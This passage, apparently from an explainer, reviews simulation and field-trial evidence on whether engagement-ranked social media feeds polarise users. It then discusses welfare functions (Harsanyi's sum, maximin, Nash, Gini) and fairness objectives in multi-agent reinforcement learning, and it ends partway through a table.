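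Both versions add up points from individual readers, so the difference between them must come from what earns points and whose points count in each ranking. A sum of engagement counts actions equally, so the bonus also gives more influence to active people. A reader with a 50 per cent chance of liking or sharing an article contributes an average of 51 points, while one with a 35 per cent chance contributes 36.

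D'Ignazi and colleagues changed the bonus and the separation of rankings together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In simulations based on the first group's behaviour, either change alone made reading more polarised, and separating the rankings had the larger effect. The evidence from people is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because only three rankings developed under each set of rules for each topic, and clicks within a ranking influence one another. The pattern still held when the researchers grouped neighbouring clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

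### Division without engagement ranking

In some simulations, opinions stay far apart or people separate even without ranking by engagement. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, used language models to play 100 users who discuss remote work. When a user posts, their contacts read the post and may change their opinions. The researchers compared this baseline with four kinds of recommendation, which either created new contacts or showed posts to additional users. All four chose users by shared contacts, two also considered similarity of opinion, and none was designed to maximise engagement.

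After 200 steps, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. But agents also read more posts with recommendations. When the researchers stopped each simulation after the same number of readings, the variance with recommendations was 0.68 to 0.72, so part of the difference came from the extra reading. The remaining gap is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.15 between baseline runs.

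Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, removed engagement from the ranking. They gave 500 language-model agents the age, party, religion and other traits of people in an American election survey. The agents could write posts about news stories, repost others' posts and follow one another. Each agent saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't follow.

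The agents mostly followed members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index equal to the share of links between parties minus the share within a party. It averaged −0.84, so about 92 per cent of links stayed within a party. Agents with more partisan views had slightly more followers.

Half of this original feed was popular posts, so its results alone can't show that division arises without engagement ranking. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. In that version, followers were much more evenly distributed, but the agents separated by party as much as before. The link between partisan views and popularity grew stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more.

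Showing agents more posts from the other party also had little effect. The most successful change favoured posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning. It moved the index to −0.74, which means about 87 per cent of links were within a party, though attention became slightly more concentrated on a few accounts. Larooij and Törnberg made their changes stronger than a company would, so they treat the results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve on real platforms.

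These results concern whom the agents follow, not whether their opinions change. They suggest that people could divide into camps even if a platform stopped maximising engagement. Törnberg (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, using a model in which users leave communities. On the subreddit r/MensRights, users whose language differed more from the group's were more likely to leave. If those who fit in least keep leaving, a community can become more uniform even if nobody seeks out similar people.

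### How far simulated users resemble people

A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a result. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, for example, division arose even with a chronological feed, which shows that it can occur without engagement ranking. The simulation can't establish how much of the division on X or Facebook has the same cause, because that depends on how closely the agents resemble people.

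The most important assumption is how users react to a post, and the models differ on it. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, users always move towards what they read. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested three language models and found that agents who read a post from the other side moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the language model. After a more moderate post from their own side, 18 to 23 per cent became more extreme. These reactions push opinions apart even without a recommender, and they may come from the language models' training rather than reflect how people react.

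To test their simulation, D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated the simulated readers' habits from the first group of participants and then predicted the second group's choices. Predicted and observed polarisation had a correlation of 0.88 across the four topics and two rankings. This supports the model as an account of what people click on in a list of articles about divisive subjects.

Language-model agents have passed a similar but narrower test. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes 13,835 agents that saw real posts from X with verified news added. The extra news made them engage with more news, as it had in a comparable study of people. The effect was similar in size after adjusting for how much news each group saw. Moving news to the top of the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it, but the study compared agents with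 people only on the added news.

Both comparisons measure what people do with posts, but not whether their opinions change afterwards. In the four-user example, each slanted post shifts its reader's opinion by 0.1. If the shift were only 0.001, the platform would gain just as many clicks, but the variance after five rounds would be 0.027 instead of 0.425. To find out which shift is closer to the truth, researchers have to change what people see and measure their opinions before and after.

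## What platform experiments show about polarisation

Researchers test whether a feed changes its readers by randomly assigning people to different feeds and later asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference. Most of these trials measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side. Participants rate their feelings towards supporters of each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some trials also ask about opinions on issues, which can change while feelings towards opponents stay the same.

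### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on several trials. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content in users' feeds and reduced their engagement with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

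In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) kept the ranking but demoted posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Other trials in the series reduced reshared posts or removed political advertisements. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that none of the four changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

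These results count against a simple version of the critics' argument. Some of the models described earlier assume that people always move towards what they read. If so, showing people fewer posts from their own side should bring the two camps closer together. Nyhan and colleagues tried this with real users and detected no such change. However, a trial can miss a small effect, and reducing exposure to these posts may not undo any harm they have already done.

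Liu and colleagues (2025) studied video recommendations on a simulated platform in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. A filter bubble is a feed that mostly shows people material they already agree with. The slanted recommendations had little short-term effect on participants, but a brief experiment can't rule out slow change. If each slanted video moved a viewer's opinion by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, ten videos would move it by 0.01, which is too little to detect. Ten a day for seven weeks would move it by 0.49 if the effects added up.

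Stray and colleagues also warn that results from simulated platforms may not apply to the ones people normally use. Other research found little evidence that YouTube's algorithm creates filter bubbles, which casts doubt on an earlier step in the argument.

Beliefs may be easier to change than feelings about political parties. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants in which simple changes to the sampling and ranking of posts affected what people came to believe. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and hostility to opponents are too rigid to change much over short periods.

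Leaving a platform can have a clearer effect. In a 2018 trial, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In a similar trial during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced participants' reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Deactivation removes posts from friends and followed accounts as well as the ranking, so these trials can't show how much of the effect comes from ranking alone.

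### Switching the ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off might not reverse the effect of turning it on. They tested both changes on X in summer 2023, without the company's help. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and 76 per cent of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 active American users who completed the trial, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

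The 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed show the effect of switching the algorithm on, and the other 3,759 show the effect of switching it off. The table shows how much each switch changed people's answers and behaviour, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they started with.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
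| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column is. That alone doesn't prove that the two switches had different effects, but the results on an index of all the questions about policies and current news make this likely. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index. If switching it off had reversed this, the change would have been −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and its reported P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

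The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27 per cent of posts, compared with 22), far fewer by news organisations (11 per cent, compared with 27), and somewhat more conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the trial, their chronological feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after using it for years still follows the accounts it led them to.

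The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial were also older, more educated and heavier users of X than the rest. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to make them comparable, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

The trial also can't show that maximising engagement caused the shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect if the algorithm favoured engagement. But the trial compared a chronological feed with X's whole system, which may reflect other choices by the company. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

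### A shift to the right and a wider spread

A shift of opinion in one direction is not the same as polarisation. In the earlier example of four users with opinions of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, moving everyone equally far to the right left the variance unchanged. If only some of them move, it can rise or fall. Here, higher numbers mean more conservative views:

| Who moves 0.1 to the right | Average opinion | Variance |
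|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.025 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Only the two on the right | 0.05 | 0.0425 |
| Only the two on the left | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

The average moves by the same amount in the last two rows, but the camps move apart in one and closer together in the other. On X, the shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the parties moved further apart on these issues, as in the third row, but the sample was too small to test the difference between parties reliably.

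In Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X, feelings towards political opponents did not detectably change. An index combining affective polarisation and party loyalty moved by −0.004 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. The trial shows that a feed can change political opinions, but provides no evidence that X's algorithm made people dislike the other side more.

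### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one type of content. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed on X and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

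The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the trial. Everyone used their normal feed for three days. The extension then changed some participants' feeds for seven days and left the rest unchanged. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In another, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to fit the reader's politics.

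| Compared with an unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the trial | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Warmth, anger and sadness are each measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, but the effects on warmth had not. That survey took place just after the trial, so it can't show whether the effects on warmth lasted for weeks.

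About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed what the researchers hoped to find. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the published version of the paper, reports a change of about two points in either direction, with no detectable difference between the parties.

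Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of reducing hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the interval for increasing them runs from −4.79 to −0.17. The true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimates. The stronger evidence is that two separate experiments, which changed the feed in opposite ways, moved people's feelings in opposite directions.

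Adding 23 per cent more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91 per cent of them, but the results don't rule out an effect proportional to the number of posts. If the effect were proportional, the increase would have lowered warmth by about 0.5 degrees, which is within the confidence interval.

Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of what they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A system that maximises engagement would keep the hostile posts to avoid even a slight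 loss.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that an engagement ranking might promote hostile posts by promoting political posts in general, without favouring hostility directly.

In a longer trial, Stray and colleagues tested five replacement rankings with 9,386 people over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. Affective polarisation also fell slightly, by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so it isn't directly comparable with the two degrees above.

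### What people think of everyone else

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues used this to test an engagement ranking whose rules they controlled. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). One group saw posts ranked by predicted engagement, another saw the latest posts first, and a third had a feed that limited the influence of extreme users.

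The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and almost 80 per cent more afterwards. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, they overestimated partisan animosity. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

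People can come to see others as more hostile without becoming more hostile themselves. Someone who reads a hundred angry posts may wrongly conclude that most people feel that way, even if they remember the posts accurately. This mistake could still matter if it makes people distrust their opponents or avoid talking to them.

Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) was better suited to detecting changes in what people saw than changes in how they felt. A referee raised this problem when the plan was for 1,600 participants, which was enough to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on attitudes. Effects in this field are usually much smaller. The referee cited a 2021 trial with 17,635 people, in which Levy asked people to subscribe to news organisations whose politics they didn't share. It had one of the larger effects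 on affective polarisation, at 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations.

### How the results fit together

The trials changed different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether feeds polarise people. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts. Switching to a chronological feed probably removes far fewer, because it still shows every hostile post from the accounts a user follows.

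Suppose an engagement ranking shows people a third more hostile posts than a chronological feed does. Switching it off would then remove a quarter of the hostile posts they see. If warmth towards the other party rises in proportion to the number of hostile posts removed, and a 91 per cent cut adds 2.11 degrees, a 25 per cent cut would add roughly 0.58 degrees. The experiment with 727 people could not reliably detect a change that small. A similar trial would need about 17,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

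Judging by the P value reported for the null result on X, the confidence interval for switching the algorithm on extends to about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. That excludes a large change in the index of party loyalty and affective polarisation over seven weeks. A change as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found is still possible, although their index measured affective polarisation alone.

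Other trials change the sources in a feed. Adding posts from the other side adds both reasonable arguments and insults. This may explain why earlier attempts to show people more from the other party had mixed results, which Piccardi and colleagues point out: one reduced polarisation and another increased it. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook could similarly have removed friendly posts along with hostile ones.

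The platforms and periods differed too. X is unusually political, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured conservative posts. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might shift opinions very differently. The Facebook and Instagram trials took place during the 2020 campaign, when many people's feelings about the parties may already have been fixed. Their participants had already used ranked feeds, as had the people on X who switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X and still found a null result for that group, so Meta's involvement is less likely to explain the earlier null results.

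The trials suggest that ranking can change what people see, what they think others feel and, in some conditions, their opinions. Directly reducing hostile posts can make people feel slightly warmer towards opponents. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary engagement ranking makes users more hostile.

### What individual randomisation leaves out

All these trials assigned feeds to individuals, so a few thousand people got a different feed while everyone else used the platform as before. Authors of posts had no reason to change what they wrote, and participants' friends went on sharing the same kinds of posts. Any harm that ranking had already done by changing what authors write, as described earlier, affected both groups.

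Let Y(d, p) be the average hostility of people whose own feed is d when a share p of everyone else has a ranked feed. Here d is 1 for a ranked feed and 0 for a chronological one. On a platform where almost everyone has a ranked feed, a trial that moves a few people to a chronological feed measures

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1).

Critics who say that ranking polarises a society are comparing a world where everyone has it with a world where nobody does. That difference is

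Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

Other people's ranked feeds can affect someone who doesn't use one. The trial's comparison of people with and without ranked feeds misses this effect because both groups experience it equally. If a person's own ranked feed raises their hostility by 1 degree and everyone else's raises it by 4, the measured effect is 1 degree when the total is 5. If their own feed has no effect, the measured effect is zero, even though ranking has raised their hostility by 4 degrees.

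The two bracketed terms can even have opposite signs, as in the TikTok survey described earlier, where the average student wanted to be paid to leave while others stayed but would have paid for everyone to leave together. A trial that removed a few randomly chosen students from TikTok would make the app look good for its users, because the other students would still be using it.

An individual trial can also overstate the benefit of a new ranking. Suppose that ranking hostile posts lower makes participants two degrees warmer towards their opponents. If the platform did this for everyone, some users might learn to express the same hostility in words that the language model doesn't recognise. If half of the hostile posts escaped detection, the benefit might be only one degree.

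Stray and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that less polarised people share less polarising material, and that politicians and journalists would write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. They also had no access to participants' phones, where most social media use takes place, so participants still saw many unchanged posts. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect from a platform-wide change, but the researchers acknowledge that their design can't estimate that effect.

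Very large trials also underestimate the effect of a feed change if many participants know one another. When someone with the new feed becomes less hostile and writes less hostile posts, friends in the control group see those posts too, so the two groups become more alike.

### Randomising whole communities

To measure the total effect, researchers could assign feeds to whole communities instead of individuals. They would choose communities whose members mostly read one another, such as the students of a college, the members of a forum or the residents of a region. Everyone in a community would get the same kind of feed, ranked or chronological, for long enough for authors to adjust, perhaps a year. The difference in outcomes between the ranked and chronological communities would then approximate Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

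The main cost is precision. People in the same community resemble each other and experience the same local events, so each extra person adds less information. Suppose a trial includes k communities of m people each, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same community. Its precision is about the same as that of an individual trial with

km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

people. With 50 regions, 10,000 people in each and a correlation of only 0.01, half a million participants provide about as much information as 4,950 people assigned individually. This is roughly the size of the trial on X. Surveying more people in each region hardly helps, because the number can never exceed k/ρ, which is 5,000 here. Researchers can improve precision by measuring each region beforehand and comparing the changes, or by finding more communities. Otherwise, such a trial would detect an effect on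 hostility only if the effect on the whole population were considerably larger than the effects found in individuals so far.

A two-stage design could separate the effect of a person's own feed from the effect of other people's. Researchers would first randomly set the share of each community that gets a chronological feed, for example 10 per cent in some communities and 90 per cent in others, and then randomly choose which members get it. They would measure the effect of a person's own feed by comparing members of the same community who have different feeds, and the effect of other people's feeds by comparing members who have the same type of feed in communities with different shares.

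Posts that cross community boundaries weaken all these designs. A national politician writes for the whole country and wouldn't change style because the ranking had changed in one region. If most political posts in a region come from outside it, a regional trial would miss most of the effect on the supply of posts. Countries with their own languages share fewer posts with other countries, but there are few of them, and they differ in many other ways.

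Researchers could also directly test how ranking affects what authors write. A platform could randomly select some authors to receive extra reach for posts that people on both sides find worthwhile, keep the normal ranking for the rest, and compare what the two groups write over several months. This would show whether authors respond to the incentive, but not how readers' feelings would change if all authors responded at once.

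Separate small platforms avoid much of this leakage. In the song chart and news ranking experiments described earlier, each group's choices affected only the ranking that later members of the same group saw. Researchers could run many such groups under each rule and let people write posts as well as choose them, but the groups would lack the friendships, reputations and professional authors of a real platform. Networks such as Bluesky offer a compromise, since an existing community could adopt a feed together without waiting for the company to run the experiment.

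## The argument for adding, and welfare functions that do not add

Experiments can show how a feed affects people, but not how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The best-known argument for adding gains and losses comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if three modest-looking conditions hold, a group's score must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Anyone who favours another kind of welfare function must reject at least one of these conditions.

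### Harsanyi's theorem

A utility is a number for how strongly a person favours an outcome, and a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Harsanyi assumed that:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that people do this if their preferences obey a few axioms. The most important is independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
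2. Society's ranking obeys the same axioms, so society also has a utility, W, and ranks lotteries by its expected value.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Let U₁, …, Uₙ be people's expected utilities under some lottery. If another lottery gives everyone the same expected utilities, everyone is indifferent between the two, so by condition 3 they have the same W. This means that W depends only on the list U₁, …, Uₙ. Now toss a coin to choose between any two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give them, and by condition 2 society's is halfway too. The same reasoning works for any other odds. The only functions that always behave like this have the form

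W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant.

Suppose two people can get utilities of (4, 0), (0, 4) or (2, 2). A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives each person an expected utility of 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (2, 2). By condition 3, society is indifferent too. By condition 2, the social value of the toss is the average of the social values of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are equal if society treats the two people alike. So (4, 0) is as good as (2, 2), even though it is less equal.

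The three conditions don't fix the weights, which could even be negative. To rule that out, society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers. To get the plain sum, it must treat people alike and measure their utilities on one scale.

Trained agents meet condition 1 by design, because each one's goal is its expected return. People meet it only roughly, and the theorem also assumes that they agree on the probabilities. The theorem does not justify adding clicks, because clicks are not anybody's utility.

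### A coin toss for one dose

The economist Peter Diamond objected to condition 2 in 1967. In a version of his example, Ann and Ben both need a medicine, but there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann is worth (1, 0), and giving it to Ben is worth (0, 1). If society considers these equally good, condition 2 implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

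The bar problem described earlier raises the same question. Giving the same 36 agents the quiet nights every week yields the same total reward as drawing lots for those nights, so maximising the total favours neither arrangement.

Harsanyi replied that officials who decide for others have even more reason to be consistent about risk than people who decide for themselves. A coin toss may stop an official from favouring friends, but the utilities can include that benefit. He also doubted that chance makes an unequal outcome fair. Luck already decides which family a child is born into, and few people think this makes inherited privilege just.

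Another defence of the sum counts the unfairness as part of the outcome. If Ben resents never having had a chance, giving the dose to Ann without a toss might be worth (1, −0.2), so the toss has the higher expected total. The theorem still holds, but it rules out less if its defenders can add a new harm whenever the sum gives an unwelcome answer.

Diamond's view also has a difficulty. Once Ann has won the toss, the outcome of giving her the dose is again certain, at (1, 0), so a planner who prefers tosses to certainties would want to toss again. The planner can stop only by taking into account that Ben has already had his chance.

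### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Amartya Sen doubted in the 1970s that the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. The theorem's utilities describe choices under risk, and the proof doesn't show that they also measure how well people's lives go. Suppose everyone's utility for lotteries is the square root of their well-being. Two people's utilities then add up to 4 whether their well-being is 9 and 1 (3 + 1) or 4 and 4 (2 + 2). The two outcomes are equally good under the theorem, although total well-being is 10 in the first and 8 in the second.

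Harsanyi thought that people's risky choices reveal how much outcomes matter to them. Someone with this square-root utility function is indifferent between a certain 4 and a coin toss between 9 and 1. On his reading, rising from 4 to 9 matters to that person as much as falling from 4 to 1, so the square root is the right measure of their well-being. He also thought that critics of the sum confused utility with money. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but utility already reflects this, so discounting extra units of utility as well would apply the same discount twice.

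Even if he is right, one person's utilities have no natural unit. If all of Ben's utilities are tripled, they describe his choices equally well, but his influence on the total triples. Harsanyi answered that people compare themselves with others all the time by imagining having another person's circumstances and tastes. He thought this worked because human psychology is broadly similar, so a comparison could be mistaken but still meaningful. Designers of artificial agents can't rely on such a similarity. When they choose the scale of each agent's rewards, they also choose how much weight that agent has in the sum.

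### Maximin, Nash and Gini

Three other welfare functions give more weight to people who have little.

- Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest reward. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls.
- Nash welfare multiplies the rewards. They must be positive, and each person's reward counts as a gain over some benchmark, such as getting no service at all.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the rewards from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds the results. With two people and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the lower reward counts twice as much as the higher one.

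| Rewards | Sum | Maximin | Nash | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | **10** | 1 | 9 | 3.67 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | **4** | **16** | **4** |

The sum ranks (9, 1) higher, and the other three functions rank (4, 4) higher. The Gini ranking depends on the weights, and (9, 1) would rank higher if the lower reward's weight were below 5/8. Equal weights rank outcomes as the sum does, while putting all the weight on the lowest reward gives maximin.

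Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, list three properties that make the Gini function attractive. It rises when someone gains and nobody loses, it does not depend on who gets which reward, and it rises when a better-off person gives a worse-off one part of the difference between them. The sum has the first two properties but not the third, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

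The Gini function differs from the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against optimising the index alone. If two people bear costs of (1, 2) under one plan and (3, 3) under another, minimising the index would select the second plan, which is worse for both.

Another family of functions connects the sum with maximin. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a formula that for two equally weighted people is

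(½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, this formula gives the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0, it approaches the square root of the product, which ranks them as Nash welfare does. When ρ is very negative, it is close to the lower reward. (4, 4) always scores 4, while (9, 1) scores 5 at ρ = 1, 4 at ρ = 0.5 and about 3 near ρ = 0. By setting ρ, designers can choose how much inequality to accept for a higher total.

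### Which comparisons each rule needs

Hall and colleagues study systems that share out scarce resources such as electricity, road space and internet capacity. They start with three requirements for any rule that combines people's ratings into a ranking for society. Society must prefer whatever everyone prefers, its ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how people rate those two, and tiny changes in the ratings must not overturn a clear preference. The choice of rule then depends on which comparisons between people the designer trusts.

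| Rule | What the designer must be able to compare |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Who is worse off, but not by how much |
| Sum | One person's gain with another's loss, but not who is better off |
| Gini | Both who is worse off and by how much |
| Nash | Each person's gains over a benchmark, with no comparison between people |

This gives a second argument for adding, which doesn't involve risk. If a designer can compare only gains and losses across people, a weighted sum is the only rule that meets the three requirements. Nash welfare needs a looser version of the second requirement, because its ranking also depends on the benchmark.

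The outcomes (9, 1) and (4, 4) show why the comparisons matter. Tripling the second person's rewards gives (9, 3) and (4, 12). The totals are now 12 and 16, so the ranking by sum reverses. The products are 27 and 48, so the Nash ranking stays the same. Adding 10 to the second person's original rewards gives (9, 11) and (4, 14). The first outcome still has the higher total, 20 to 18, but the lowest rewards are now 9 and 4, so the maximin ranking reverses.

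Sen had another worry about adding utilities, which arises even when they can be compared between people. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide. Ben's utility from x dollars is 2√x. Ann has a disability and gets half as much utility from any amount, or √x.

| Rule | Ben's money | Ann's money | Ben's utility | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $80 | $20 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Nash, or Gini with 2/3 and 1/3 | $50 | $50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
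| Maximin | $20 | $80 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Maximising the sum gives Ann less money because she benefits less from it, so she is worse off in both money and the benefit she gets from it. Hall and colleagues observe a similar pattern in a simulated wireless network. When they maximised the total quality of three video streams, the transmitter gave all its power to the users with the best connection.

Maximin has the opposite fault. Suppose one person gets 1 and 99 others get 100 each, and a new plan would give the first person 1.01 and the others 2 each. Maximin favours the new plan, although the 99 lose 9,702 in total and the first person gains only 0.01. Harsanyi objected to Rawls with a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. Maximin gives it to the patient who also has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months, rather than to the one who is otherwise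 healthy.

Nash welfare rules out the plan for the hundred people but still allows transfers in which one person loses much more than another gains. Moving from (1, 100) to (2, 51) raises the product of the two utilities from 100 to 102, although one person loses 49 and the other gains 1.

### Rules that need a memory

The sum of everyone's returns can be calculated by adding up what they all receive at each step. An agent that maximises this sum can therefore ignore who received what earlier, but under the other rules the best action can depend on it.

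*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the last action gives a reward of 1 to one of two people. If they already have (10, 2), they end with (11, 2) or (10, 3). With Gini weights of 2/3 on the lower total and 1/3 on the higher, these score 5 and 5.33, so the second person should get the last reward. If they already have (2, 10), the first person should get it. The final total is 13 in every case, so maximising the sum does not favour either choice.

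The solution is to add everyone's running totals to what the agent observes, and to reward each action by how much it changes the welfare score. When the totals are (10, 2), the score is 4.67. Giving the reward to the second person raises the score by 0.67, and giving it to the first raises it by 0.33. These changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so ordinary learning methods can use them.

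The extra information makes learning harder. If each of seven agents may have collected anything from 0 to 100 apples, there are about 10¹⁴ possible lists of totals. Neural networks can generalise across similar lists, but in a decentralised team each agent also needs the others' totals. Credit assignment remains a problem too. The difference reward described earlier works with any group score, but when the score isn't a sum, the other agents' contributions no longer cancel completely.

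Choosing a fair objective doesn't guarantee a fair result. In one test by Siddique and colleagues, a single agent harvests four kinds of crop, and fairness means collecting some of each. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, on either the total or a Gini function.

| Algorithm | Trained on the sum: total | Lowest crop | Trained on Gini: total | Lowest crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 483 | 52 |
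| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 619 | 0.05 |

Only the PPO agent learned to harvest every crop, and its total was 31 per cent lower. That gap doesn't show the true loss from fairness, because the sum-trained PPO agent had not found the highest total. When the researchers used a second network to steer the trained agent, scoring each action by its effect on welfare, the total rose to 804, though the lowest crop was still only 0.03. In another test, with sea otters and the abalone they eat, Gini training and steering both protected the smaller population better. Each crop result comes from five training runs.

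### Fair expectations and fair outcomes

A designer who replaces the sum with another welfare function also has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over possible outcomes, a choice that makes no difference for a sum. To compute expected welfare, the designer scores each outcome and then averages the scores. To compute the welfare of expected returns, the designer averages each person's return across outcomes and then scores the set of averages.

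Hall and colleagues illustrate this with a chore that two agents must do twice. An agent that does it alone bears a cost of 10, and if they share it, each bears 8. The aim is to minimize the higher of the two agents' total costs.

| Policy | Higher of the expected costs | Expected value of the higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share the chore both times | 16 | 16 |
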